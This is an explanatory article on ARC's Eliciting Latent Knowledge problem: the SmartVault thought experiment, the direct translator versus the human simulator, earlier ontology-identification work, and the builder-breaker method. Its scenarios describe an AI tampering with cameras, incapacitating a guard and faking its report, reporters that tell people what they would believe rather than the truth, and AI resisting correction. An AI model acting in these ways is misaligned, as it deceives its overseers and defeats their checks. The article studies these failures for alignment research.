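# Why the Eliciting Latent Knowledge Program Declined to Assume Readable Representations

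## The SmartVault problem and the assumption at issue

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. The problem is how to train a neural network to report honestly what it has learned about the world, including facts its developers cannot check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded by Paul Christiano, posed the problem under this name in December 2021. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) goes through a series of training methods and describes situations in which each of the main ones would fail.

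ARC did not assume that the network stores its knowledge in a form that people could find and recognise. If it did, developers could look up the answer, and much of the difficulty would go away. ARC built the problem around the SmartVault example, which shows how this assumption would help.

### A vault, a diamond and a camera

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that holds a diamond. It has many sensors and actuators, which in the right combination can stop even a sophisticated robbery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators, so an AI system does it. The system is built around a predictor, a trained network that forecasts what the camera will record if the vault carries out a given sequence of actions, based on what the camera has shown so far. People judge these forecasts, and a second model learns to imitate their judgements. A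 search procedure then searches through many action sequences and picks one whose forecast looks good.

Many action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so people judge the predicted video rather than the plan itself. Suppose one sequence traps the thief, while another lets the thief take the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The two predicted videos look alike, so they get similar scores. If the second sequence is easier to carry out, the search may well select it. This can happen without any intent to deceive, as long as the system is good at finding plans that look right on camera.

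Christiano and colleagues thought extra cameras and more attentive judges would help, but did not want to depend on them. A capable enough system might find plans that defeat every sensor at once. An owner who has to keep adding sensors is by then also protecting the diamond from the vault's own AI. Even a guard who walks in to check is one more sensor, and in the worst case Christiano and colleagues considered, the system incapacitates the guard and writes the guard's report.

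There is some hope of solving the problem because the predictor has to account for the tampering. Its forecast shows a diamond on the pedestal after the diamond has gone. If the predictor had missed the picture in front of the lens, it would have forecast an empty pedestal. So the tampering must play a part somewhere in the computation behind the forecast, even though the output doesn't mention it. A trained network's latent knowledge consists of facts like this, which it uses to make its predictions but does not include in its output.

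"Latent" here means hidden from the people who ask. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) makes this explicit and notes that an AI system can know more than its questioners even when both receive the same data. For example, a drone may stream its laser-ranging measurements to an operator who can't interpret them, while the drone's software infers the shapes and distances of the objects around it. The paper also distinguishes honesty from truth. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99 per cent accuracy will sometimes make a decision that is honest but wrong. ELK requires honesty in this sense, which means the network should report its own best estimate even if that estimate is wrong.

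The questions are meant to be easy to understand. In the discussion under ARC's announcement of the report, Ajeya Cotra wrote that the method of theft could be beyond human understanding, as long as the outcome was not. A thief might use technology that no person could understand even with an explanation, but "is the diamond in the room?" would still have a clear answer.

### The predictor's model and the human's

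If the owner could ask the predictor whether the video shows what is really happening, they could reject a plan after a single "no", without understanding how the tampering worked. But the predictor outputs only video. ARC proposes adding a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. The network then uses what the predictor has worked out about the situation for both the forecast and the answers. Whether the proposal succeeds depends on which reporter the training produces.

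To reason about that on paper, one needs some picture of the internal state. Christiano and colleagues used a Bayes net, which is a set of variables with arrows between them, where an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. Each variable comes with a rule giving the probability of its values once the values of its "parents" (the variables with arrows into it) are known. Multiplying these rules together gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

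P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | parents of v₁) × … × P(vₙ | parents of vₙ)

Inference starts from the variables that somebody has observed, holds them fixed, and works out how probable each value of the others has become.

The predictor's net might have one variable for every point (x, y, z) in and around the vault, whose value is whatever occupies that point. Other variables could represent details like the voltage on a wire in the camera. The human's net is much coarser. It might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country", and another for whether the camera is working. The parts that the two nets plainly share are the vault's actions and the video before and after them.

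A real network is unlikely to be as tidy as a Bayes net, and ARC expected a mix of heuristics, correlations and special-purpose models. ARC defended the simplification on the grounds that a network could plausibly use Bayes nets to reason about some of the world some of the time, and its rules reject any training method that fails in a plausible case. It acknowledged that messiness could change the scale at which a training method fails. As a caricature, a method that fails once a pure Bayes net reaches a billion parameters might keep working in a messier system up to a trillion.

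### Training on the easy questions

The natural first attempt, which ARC called the baseline, trains the reporter on cases that people understand. A weak AI operates the actuators, so human judges can tell everything that happened from the video and the list of actions. The AI may sometimes tamper with the camera, but only clumsily. The judges answer questions about these episodes, and gradient descent, the standard procedure for gradually adjusting a network's parameters to reduce its errors, tunes the reporter until its answers match theirs. The owner then uses the reporter on the plans of a much stronger AI and hopes the reporter still behaves well.

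The hope is reasonable, because the predictor has already built a model of the situation, and putting that model into words might be the most natural way to answer. But at least two very different reporters would perform perfectly in training.

The direct translator is the reporter that the owner wants. It takes the probabilities that the predictor has inferred for all the variables in its net and computes each variable in the human's net as a function of them. For the diamond's location, it searches the points (x, y, z) for the diamond and sets the human variable to the option that covers those coordinates. It then answers from whichever human variables a person would consult. Christiano and colleagues had no general recipe for these functions and no proof that they always exist. Their intuition was that both nets predict well because both correspond to the same reality, so a translation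 can go from the predictor's net to reality and from there to the human's net.

The other is the human simulator. It takes from the predictor only the first part of the video, the actions, and the forecast of the second part, and ignores everything else the predictor has computed. It then simulates what a person would infer from seeing these, fills in the human variables accordingly, and answers from them.

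An example with invented numbers shows how the human simulator and the direct translator can give different answers. Suppose a person thinks, before seeing the outcome, that there is a 95 per cent chance the diamond will stay in the vault and an independent 0.1 per cent chance that somebody has rigged the camera to show a diamond regardless. The video will show a diamond if the diamond is there or if the camera is rigged, which has a probability of 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.95005. By Bayes' rule, a person who sees the diamond on video should believe it is in the vault with probability 0.95 / 0.95005, or more than 99.99 per cent. The human simulator performs this calculation and answers "yes". The direct translator answers "no" if the predictor's variables represent the diamond as being in the robber's pack and a picture as being in front of the lens.

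Christiano had already written the contrast in symbols in an earlier post, *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. Let q be a question and ω the video. Let s be a history of the world in human terms, with P the human's probabilities over such histories and O(s) the video that s would produce; s′, P′ and O′ are the AI's counterparts. The function Answer reads the reply to a question off a probability distribution over human histories. Then:

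HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

The second line adds c, a map from the AI's histories to the human's. The human simulator doesn't use c, because it gets from one model to the other through the video. In the post's example, the camera shows a cat in two histories. In one the cat is really in the room, and in the other a hacker has made the camera show a cat. The map c sends the first to "real" and the second to "fake", while the human simulator sends both to "real", because that is what a person would infer from the video.

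The same pattern holds in the vault when somebody asks whether the diamond is in the room:

| What happens | In the training data? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and covers the lens with a picture whose edges show | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and the video looks entirely normal | No | "No" | "Yes" |

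More examples like those in the first three rows will not separate the two reporters, because both give the same answers there and so have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The last row would separate them, but judges who see only the video and the actions cannot label it correctly. Which reporter gradient descent finds then depends on the biases of the training procedure. If it finds the human simulator, the reporter will give the wrong answer whenever a plan fools a person watching the video, so the owner is no better off than without it.

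### When the human answers contain mistakes

So far the labels have been perfect. Suppose instead that the judges answer 10,000 training questions and get three wrong because the video misled them. The human simulator reproduces their reasoning, so it gives the same three wrong answers and matches all 10,000 labels. The direct translator answers those three questions correctly and is penalized for each. Training that only minimizes loss will therefore favor the simulator. This advantage comes from mistakes that follow from how people interpret evidence, which are the mistakes to expect when the evidence is deceptive. Accidental labeling errors would not have this effect, because imitating a person's reasoning does not predict them.

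Friedl and colleagues proved a version of this. In their setting, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that performs optimally under all changes of circumstance is an "evaluation simulator", their name for the human simulator when the judge may be a machine. The theorem concerns an ideal learner, and real learners are less thorough. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) review evidence that strong language models trained on a weaker model's labels avoid some of its errors and pick up others. They suggest that the errors these models pick up are systematic and can be reproduced by a simple rule, such as consistently rewarding agreement with the user.

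ARC mostly set label errors aside for practical reasons. One could penalise only those answers that a person confidently finds worse than some alternative, train an AI critic to point out how a label might be mistaken, or recheck the few examples that had an unusually large influence on the reporter. A method that favoured the direct translator under perfect labels would also work with a few bad ones. If 10,000 examples were enough to train the honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 should do no harm. Christiano and colleagues thought the tie under perfect labels was the deeper obstacle, because cleaner data would not break it.

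The second theorem of Friedl and colleagues concerns that tie. In their example, a network learns to judge whether pieces of computer code are correct, using labels from a human engineer who gets every training example right. Predicting whether the code is correct and predicting what the engineer would say both fit that data perfectly, but they give different answers on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to spot. Under the theorem, training may produce the simulator if the evaluator would err somewhere outside the training conditions and the training strategy does not distinguish between agents that perform equally well within them. Friedl and colleagues do not estimate how often this would happen. They also assume that the developer and the network share one set of variables, so the theorem does not cover ontology mismatch, a difference between the concepts a network uses and those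 that people use.

The word "indifferent" limits the theorem. The result would not apply to a developer who had a reason to prefer the direct translator other than its answers in training. The obvious place to look for such a reason is inside the predictor.

### Three strengths of the assumption

"The network's knowledge is readable" can mean several things, some of which would help much more than others. All concern the network's activations, the numbers its units compute as they process an input.

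The weakest version of the assumption is that some function of the network's activations tracks whether the diamond is in the room, even when the camera image is misleading. This is close to ARC's informal test for knowledge, which requires a feature of the computation that is "robustly correlated" with the fact and that lowers the network's loss because of that correlation. Harris and colleagues describe the hypothesis behind ELK in similar terms, with internal features tracking the truth while the outputs track what an evaluator can currently observe.

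This assumption ensures that there is something to elicit but gives no way to find it. The function could take any form, and its description could be longer than the predictor's. Searching the activations for a function that fits the labelled examples can also return the human simulator, since it needs only the video and the actions, which the activations also contain.

A stronger assumption is that the feature is a simple function of the activations. At the extreme, one neuron stands for the diamond being in the room. A looser version allows a weighted sum of many activations, with the answer "yes" when the sum passes some threshold:

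w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b > 0

Here the h's are activations, the w's are weights and b sets the threshold. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on a network's activations, can learn the weights from labelled examples. The formula has only d + 1 numbers to fit, however complex the network is.

If developers could count on this, they would have far fewer candidates to consider. They could check neurons by hand, or train the reporter with a penalty that keeps it too small to do much more than a lookup. A reporter that small could not carry out a person's whole chain of inference from the video, so it could not be the human simulator described above. Christiano and colleagues accepted that getting answers would be relatively straightforward in the single-neuron case, either by training or by interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks. The hard cases for them were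 those where a familiar concept is a very complicated function of the internals. A predictor might, for instance, track atoms and have no variable for diamonds. The function would then have to recognise a diamond in an arrangement of atoms before it could locate it.

Favoring simple reporters still does not fully rule out the simulator. A predictor that forecasts people's actions well will probably have to model their beliefs, so it may contain a neuron for "the human thinks there is a diamond" alongside the neuron for the diamond. The two are equally easy to read, and they agree on every example that people have labelled correctly. A probe trained on those examples could learn to read the belief neuron, or a blend of both, and the mistake would not show in its training score. Even a small reporter could then be a simulator, because the predictor would already have worked out what the human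 believes.

The strongest assumption closes that gap by adding that a person could tell the feature for the fact apart from the feature for what a human would believe. Christiano and colleagues suggested that, in the simplest case, a person might do this by looking at how the two neurons relate to others. If the pedestal had a scale under it, the diamond neuron should feed into the prediction of the scale's reading. The belief neuron should depend on what the video will show and feed into predictions of what the guards will say. Tracing those connections would give a person a basis for choosing between the two neurons, which the labelled examples do not provide.

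Under these assumptions, the owner could answer the question about the diamond without relying on a reporter to generalise honestly. Developers would find the candidate features, work out which one tracks the diamond, and read it for each plan, including plans like the one in the last row of the table. They could also use those readings as labels to train a reporter on the cases of hidden tampering that human judges get wrong. The human simulator would make the same mistakes as the judges in those cases, so training would penalise it.

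## How the worst-case method took shape, 2011 to 2021

ARC's report combined two older lines of work. Researchers had been asking since at least 2011 how to find human concepts inside an AI's model of the world, and this became the problem ARC tried to solve. Christiano had also been developing a method in which he gave up on an algorithm as soon as he could tell a plausible story of how it fails. ARC followed this method, so it would not solve the problem by assuming that networks store their knowledge in readable form.

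### From ontological crises to the pointers problem

The earliest account of the problem that ARC knew of is Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). De Blanc imagined an AI that models the world with classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the goal does too. The AI then switches to a quantum model, which may contain no atoms, and its goal no longer refers to anything in the model. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states and objects in a model. Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of sensory input, which stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejected this because the input is only a proxy for what happens in the world, and the AI may learn to manipulate it.

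He proposed to translate the goal instead. Let O₀ be the old model, O₁ the new one, and U a function that gives every state of O₀ a score. If a map φ turns each state of O₁ into a probability distribution over the states of O₀, then U combined with φ gives scores to the states of the new model. To find φ, de Blanc required that each model be able to simulate the other. Let the matrix Tˣ hold the probabilities of moving between states when the agent takes action x, let A hold the probability of each observation in each state, and let φ⁻¹ be a second map that goes from O₀ to O₁. A search program then looks for the two maps that come closest to satisfying

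φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ ≈ T₁ˣ  φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ ≈ T₀ˣ  A₀φ ≈ A₁  A₁φ⁻¹ ≈ A₀

The leftmost condition means that translating a state into the old model, predicting an action's effect there, and translating the result back gives roughly what the new model predicts.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions and then learns that it has five. The best of ten runs matched the ends of the two corridors almost perfectly and split the middle position of the longer one about evenly between the two middle positions of the shorter one. The translated goal gave a score of 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to every other position, as hoped. De Blanc called the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite list of states and takes too much computation when the list is long. It also needs both models as explicit tables, which nobody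 has for a trained neural network.

De Blanc's employer, the Singularity Institute, later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the problem stayed on its agenda. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a paper by Nate Soares on two related tasks: inferring from sensory data what kind of universe the agent is in, and pursuing complex goals in that universe.

*Ontology identification*, a page on LessWrong, a discussion site that many alignment researchers use, describes the difficulty more fully. Its example is an imaginary AI meant to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond has a precise definition, since each of its carbon atoms bonds to four others. The AI has unlimited computing power and searches through all possible programs for those that best predict its sensory input. The best program presumably represents the AI's surroundings somehow,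 but the AI's developers understand only the program's output. There is no general rule for working out the number of diamonds from an arbitrary program. In an extreme case, the program might simulate a universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves, and get its predictions from that civilisation. Counting diamonds would then require finding the civilisation inside the program and the concept of diamond inside the civilisation's thinking.

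Fixing the format of the model in advance can also go wrong. Suppose the developers allow only models made of classical atoms. The simplest such model that fits the results of quantum experiments is an enormous classical computer that simulates quantum physics and controls what the AI's webcam shows. The AI would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary world outside that computer and ignore real diamonds. The LessWrong page's tentative remedy is a richer language for models, in which the best description of the world would already include diamond as a category that developers know how to look up. Developers would then be requiring the AI's model to be readable from the start.

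Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI approached the problem through training labels. In Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, one person puts objects on a pedestal in front of an AI's webcam, and a second person presses a button when they see a strawberry there. The AI is supposed to learn the concept "strawberry". But each label comes at the end of a chain of causes that runs from the strawberry farm to the pedestal, the second person's judgement and then the button. Concepts near the end of the chain fit the labels better. If the second person slips on a banana peel and presses the button while a scarf is on the pedestal, no fact about strawberries can explain the press, but "whatever makes someone press the button" still fits. Experiments would not correct the AI, because a plastic strawberry that fools the second person also leads to a press.

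In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) asked what human concepts refer to. People care about things they infer but cannot observe, such as whether a stranger they will never meet is happy. Their values therefore depend on latent variables in their own model of the world. An AI might try to learn these values by showing people pictures from several possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. If people notice a genocide only when it appears in pictures of the news, the AI may learn that they prefer unreported genocides to reported ones.

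To do better, the AI needs to know which features of the world, or of its own model, correspond to the human variables. Some of these variables may correspond to nothing, as when a person values the happiness of ghosts. An AI that adopts the human model may predict badly, but a better model may not define the things people value. Wentworth still expected some human variables to have counterparts. Even an alien with a radically different model could recognise the pattern people call a tree, because examining one tree helps predict what others are like.

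### What ARC changed

Christiano and colleagues credited MIRI's researchers with taking an interest in this problem long before ARC did. They regarded Yudkowsky's strawberry example as essentially the same counterexample as their human simulator, the reporter that answers with what a person would believe. They thought Wentworth's question was essentially equivalent to ontology identification, and they said much of what set their own version apart was framing.

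Some of the changes, though, affect how much one may assume about a network. Earlier writers had mostly discussed how to design an agent whose goals survive a change of model, whereas ARC started from whatever network gradient descent produces. In its statement of the problem, a developer already has an architecture, a loss and a training procedure. A solution must make this system answer questions honestly while using similar computation in training, running in a similar time and predicting about as well. Replacing the network with a transparent model that needed far more computation or predicted much worse would not solve the problem.

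ARC also presumed less about what the network contains. De Blanc's method needs a list of states, and the LessWrong page describes a search for a language in which diamond is a natural category. Christiano and colleagues had what they called a "weaker presumption" that the predictor's workings would resemble a world model in the usual sense. They reserved the term "ontology identification" for the special case in which the network reasons by inference in a probabilistic model and the main difficulty is matching that model to the human one. The Bayes net in the SmartVault is an example of this case. The LessWrong page mentions a type of Bayes net as a format that designers might impose, whereas ARC used one as an example of how a predictor might happen to work.

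ARC required a solution to handle only "narrow" elicitation, which covers questions that people already understand and whose answers would be unambiguous to anyone who knew what was happening. It set aside the borderline cases that earlier work had often dwelt on. For example, the LessWrong page discusses whether a diamond-making AI should count carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, and compares this to the question of whether chimpanzees are persons.

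In one of ARC's examples, an AI describes the world as constantly changing fields, and somebody asks it whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago. If nobody has touched the chair, the AI should answer "yes", even though its model may not represent the chair as a single lasting object. If somebody has secretly swapped the chair for a copy, it would be plainly wrong to answer that nothing has happened to it, even if the swap relied on physics that no person understands. But if tiny machines in Bob's neurons cause him to say "7" when Alice asks for a random number, ARC would accept "chance" as the explanation, because people have no more detailed account of such a choice that the machines would make false.

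Christiano and colleagues thought there was a good chance that narrow answers would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. They sketched a scheme in which a person considers possible versions of themselves a day from now and picks the one they would most trust to make decisions. To choose, the person uses ELK to ask ordinary questions about each version, such as whether it has missed a meal. The chosen version picks a successor in the same way, and so on. The AI then chooses its actions by predicting how much the last person in the chain would like them. People who had been given time to think would answer the hard questions about what is good, and the AI would only have to answer mundane ones.

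The scheme assumes the AI can keep people safe and fairly happy while it pursues complex plans. Small errors could also build up along the chain. Christiano and colleagues replied that people already take this risk, because their everyday choices affect who they will be tomorrow.

### Christiano's alternation between algorithms and failure stories

Earlier in 2021, Christiano had described his approach in *My research methodology*. He aimed to avoid what he called egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most possible techniques for avoiding this depend on facts about what neural networks learn, how they generalise and how they change as they get larger. Christiano wanted an algorithm that would work however those facts turned out. Nobody knew what future AI would look like or how fast it would advance, but he thought an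 algorithm that had survived a very wide range of imagined failures would still have a good chance of working.

He also had an intuition that the goal was achievable. In the discussion under the post, he compared egregious misalignment to a malicious file that, when unzipped, records the user's keystrokes and sends them to a remote server. He thought programmers should be able to prevent that by writing the software properly, however compression works. Yudkowsky objected that nobody could yet sketch code that would prevent the corresponding failure in AI.

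The work consisted of proposing a plausible algorithm, thinking of a plausible story about how it could fail, and then looking for an algorithm that handles that story. One of Christiano's stories concerned imitative generalisation, an algorithm that searches for a model of the world that people can understand and use to make predictions. In the story, the best model describes everything as atoms and derives the training data directly from the simulated atoms. The model doesn't have to represent how atoms relate to the things people care about, so people who adopt it still cannot tell whether somebody has hacked the camera.

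Christiano found that the story contradicted itself, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer. He changed the story so that the AI reasons about some parts of the world in a rough, high-level way but still uses a model that is lower-level than the human one, or simply alien. This removed the contradiction but not the difficulty, so he went back to improving or replacing the algorithm.

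Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked Christiano when such a story becomes compelling enough to act on. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible "until proven implausible". If a story conflicted with something he knew about the world, he might add an explicit assumption and discard every story that violated it. He could add an assumption about readable representations this way, but someone would first have to show that networks without them conflict with what we know.

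Christiano hoped to find a precise algorithm for which he could tell no failure story. Developers would then build and test it. If every algorithm failed, he would try to combine the failure stories into an account of why alignment might be impossible. He counted that as a success too, because the account could show which further empirical assumptions any workable approach would need.

### The builder and the breaker

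ARC's report turns this alternation into a game between a builder, who proposes training strategies, and a breaker, who looks for cases in which they fail. One person can play both roles. With the SmartVault baseline as the example, a round goes as follows:

1. The builder proposes a strategy, such as training the reporter on questions that people can answer confidently.
2. The breaker describes a test case in which it might fail. Here the predictor and the human use different Bayes nets.
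3. The builder describes the reporter they hope to get in that case, which is the direct translator.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead, which is the human simulator.
5. The builder may argue that the scenario is implausible. They can ask for more detail and look for inconsistencies, or argue that training would produce the good reporter after all.

If the builder's argument succeeds, the breaker must find a new test case. If it fails, the breaker wins the round and the builder needs a new strategy. In practice, the builder can often revise the desired reporter first. Christiano and colleagues hoped the game would end with a strategy that looks sound in theory and is ready for experiments. It could also end with a test case that defeats every strategy they can think of and undermines the intuition that ELK should be possible.

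To win, the breaker must show that the model gave a bad answer despite knowing better. This involves three claims:

- The model understands the question. It is enough if the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question that clarifies what the words mean.
- The answer is unambiguously wrong. Quickly swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with the real one is a clear case of theft. Replacing its carbon atoms one by one over many years is not, so the breaker should not rely on that.
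- The model knows that the answer is wrong. The best evidence is that it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event happened.

Neither player has to specify everything. The breaker first tries to defeat a whole family of strategies at once, and the builder fills in details only if that is difficult. But either player must be able to give more detail when asked, as a mathematician who gives an informal proof expects to be able to formalise it. If nobody can make a vague counterexample precise, Christiano and colleagues take that as a sign that they have relied too much on their intuitions.

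The builder cannot dismiss a test case as unlikely. A predictor that reasons with a Bayes net is logically and physically possible, so the strategy has to work for it. If the builder relies on a readable neuron for the diamond, the breaker can describe a predictor without one, and evidence that most networks have such neurons would not be a valid reply. The builder would have to show that a capable predictor must have such a neuron, or that training would still find the direct translator without it.

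A builder may still legitimately object that a simple test case leaves out an important property of real learning, and ask for a test case that includes it. ARC also excluded some artificial failures, such as a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana". It expected realistic regularisation, meaning penalties or limits on the reporter during training, to prevent those.

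Another argument for starting with simple cases is that nothing about reasoning with a Bayes net forces a reporter to lie, so it would be odd if a strategy that worked on messy networks failed on a Bayes net. In *My research methodology*, Christiano wrote that he had seen no alignment scheme that works because a model is complex. A bigger, messier model is more likely to have some neurons that people can easily understand, but less likely to be understandable throughout. He accepted that a scheme might handle simple reasoning and fail on complex reasoning, in which case he would move on to the complex cases later.

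Yudkowsky had described a related approach in 2015, called the "methodology of foreseeable difficulties". ARC said it was more willing than Yudkowsky to accept strange but possible counterexamples. It was also more interested in the day-to-day process of research, and it did not claim that its method was necessary for aligning powerful AI.

### ARC's reasons for the worst-case standard

ARC's main reason was the fear that a method that works for human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, before anyone has time to develop another. Methods that rely on AI being unable to outsmart people are especially at risk. In a December 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano estimated that one to five years would pass between AI systems that double human productivity and AI systems that make human labour obsolete. He reasoned that the cost of getting the same result from AI halves roughly every year,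 and that once AI does the work of researchers and labourers, each halving is a little like doubling the workforce. He guessed that Yudkowsky would see a good chance of the gap being only about a month.

Christiano and colleagues also worried that the failures they had in mind might be hard to study until AI is capable enough to be dangerous, so good results on today's networks might be weak evidence about later ones. Both concerns depend on forecasts. If progress were slow and failures appeared early, developers would have more time to replace a method that relied on properties of current networks, and the case for the worst-case standard would be weaker.

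Another reason to study the worst case, whatever the speed of progress, is that researchers can test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one. Thinking of a single way for an algorithm to fail is often easier than describing how it behaves in practice. Simple and extreme cases are fair tests of a strategy that is supposed to work everywhere, so researchers don't have to wait for messy experiments. The demanding goal also narrows the search by ruling out many ideas quickly. Even if no strategy passed, Christiano and colleagues expected developers to learn from the counterexamples what to measure and watch for in real systems.

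Christiano was unsure of success. In *My research methodology* he put the chance of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 per cent. In the ELK report he gave perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a worst-case solution to ELK exists, and a 25 per cent chance of progress within a year that would qualitatively change the picture. He also thought there was a good chance, perhaps 50 per cent, that theory would produce no big insights and only empirical work would matter, so he wanted theoretical and applied research to go on in parallel.

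## December 2021: why better training data did not exclude the human simulator

In the SmartVault baseline, every training label recorded what a person concluded from the video and the actions, so a reporter that copied those conclusions scored perfectly. One remedy is to find cases where somebody knows what happened but a person watching the video would get it wrong. The direct translator would answer these correctly and the human simulator would not, so training on them would favour the direct translator. Christiano had already suggested a more complex labelling process as one of three steps towards honest answers in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021).

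Christiano and colleagues tried three ways of collecting such cases, and each time they could describe a better-informed human simulator that would still pass.

Friedl and colleagues later proved a theorem about perfect labels that gives a general reason to expect this, because better data helps only until the evaluator meets a case they would get wrong. Developers can learn to check more than they could before, just as astronomers inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Gottfried Galle saw the planet through a telescope in September 1846. But Friedl and colleagues doubt that developers will ever be able to observe every fact that interests them.

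### A human operator who tries to fool the observer

The first idea was to have a trusted person operate the vault and ask them to fool observers. The operator, rather than an observer, then answers the training questions. Operators start from an effect they want, such as hiding a theft from the camera, work out how to produce it, and act accordingly. They therefore know things about the result that an equally clever observer may not think of.

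Suppose the camera's software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and builds the plan around number 9. The observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. An observer who checks three vulnerabilities at random has a 3 per cent chance of including the right one, so a reporter that imitates the observer will get most of these questions wrong. The direct translator will do much better, because it will get a question wrong only when the operator's trick also fools the predictor.

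But the operator's plan still consists of human ideas, and the observer would understand it if the operator explained it. A reporter could therefore reason like an observer with unlimited patience. It would go through all hundred vulnerabilities, find that the actions exploit number 9, and report the tampering. Its answers would match the operator's labels even though it uses only human concepts.

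No real reporter could do this perfectly. For example, an operator could encrypt some text, and an observer with the same abilities would need exponentially long to decrypt it. But the bad reporter only has to do its best. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the video will look normal after the operator's attack, it has presumably identified the vulnerability, and Christiano and colleagues argued that a reporter doing its best within human concepts would identify it too. If the predictor misses the attack, the direct translator also gives the wrong answer. The direct translator therefore doesn't score better on any training example.

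The two reporters give different answers after training. A superhuman AI might exploit a fact about transistors to corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look innocuous to people, who don't know the physics involved. The direct translator would report this attack, but even the most patient observer would not think of it. Imitating the operator would not help either, because a human operator who set off such an attack would probably have done so by accident and would be as surprised as the observer.

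This counterexample is strong because it hardly depends on how the predictor works. People can understand whatever they do on purpose, so operators' labels alone cannot distinguish the truth from what a person would conclude after enough thought. Two steps are less certain. First, the predictor finds the exploit in its own terms, but the reporter has to find it again in human terms. That may take a lot of computation, which matters once training penalises slow reporters. Second, ARC conceded that a lucky accident is not really the most likely explanation for an attack that works perfectly. It thought a network might still generalise that way, because its training data would contain nothing as improbable as such an attack.

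ARC still considered such data useful. Christiano and colleagues wrote that if they were handed a powerful AI with very little time to prepare, they would collect labels from different people who might make different mistakes, label a few cases extremely carefully, and include cases designed to be hard for a bad reporter. They would also try to train some reporters on data held out from the predictor, so that it could not be sure what the human evaluators could detect.

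### AI assistants that extend human science

If people lack certain concepts, they could try to acquire them. ARC used "doing science" broadly, for all the ways people improve their model of the world, including reading, arguing, observing and running experiments. Without help, people might not keep up with a fast-learning AI, so the second strategy has AI assistants do much of this work and explain the results. A human operator then uses the improved understanding to run the vault and label what happens. Some of the new plans will rely on ideas that were not in the original human model, so a reporter that reasons perfectly within that model will get them wrong.

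The assistants might themselves be untrustworthy. Researchers have proposed several ways around this:

- In debate, AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge.
- In iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions with the help of AI systems that handle the parts, and a new system learns to imitate the result.
- In recursive reward modelling, AI systems help people evaluate the work of other AI systems.

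Methods such as debate and amplification train AI only on tasks that people can keep dividing until they can check the smallest pieces directly. Christiano and colleagues listed many open problems with these methods but assumed for the sake of argument that the methods work and that the AI assistants honestly report what they find. Christiano had spent some time on the obstacles to debate and amplification, and he thought the most severe were those that remain even in this optimistic case.

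The remaining obstacle is that training assistants to teach people everything the predictor has learned may take far more computation than training the predictor. Gradient descent gave the predictor its knowledge without anyone understanding the changes, whereas people change their minds through arguments and experiments that they understand. There is no obvious reason why these two processes should take the same effort to acquire the same knowledge, and either could take less for a given kind of knowledge.

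ARC's example was AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A more powerful successor might predict shapes very well, but a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does might cost much more to train. In an extreme case, the best way to make predictions about biology would be to train large networks on biological data, and people might understand nothing about these networks except that they predict well.

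With a limited budget, the assistants can pass on only part of what the predictor has learned. The new bad reporter gives the best answers it can using the most advanced model that people can reach on that budget. As far as the people and their assistants can tell, it answers every training question correctly. It fails when the vault's AI tampers with the sensors in a way that can be detected only with the knowledge the assistants could not pass on.

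### Why the cost counts

This is a counterexample only because ARC required a solution to be cheap. It compared every proposal with an "unaligned benchmark", the system that developers would train if they ignored the problem, and allowed only a small amount of extra computation. Ideally the extra would grow more slowly than the benchmark's own cost. If C is the cost of the benchmark and E(C) the extra cost of making it honest, then

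E(C) / C → 0 as C grows

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the benchmark costs 100 units and that assistants able to explain everything it learns cost another 1,000. A developer willing to spend 1,100 could bring human understanding up to the predictor's level, and the operators could then label every kind of attack that the predictor understands. The counterexample doesn't show that this would fail, only that a developer with 110 units to spend might have to stop before human understanding reached that level.

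ARC insisted on the limit because it worried that if systems that search for incomprehensible plans turned out to be very effective, other developers would have a strong incentive to build them even if they were dangerous. Christiano and colleagues wanted to remove that incentive by making the honest system almost as cheap and capable as the dangerous one.

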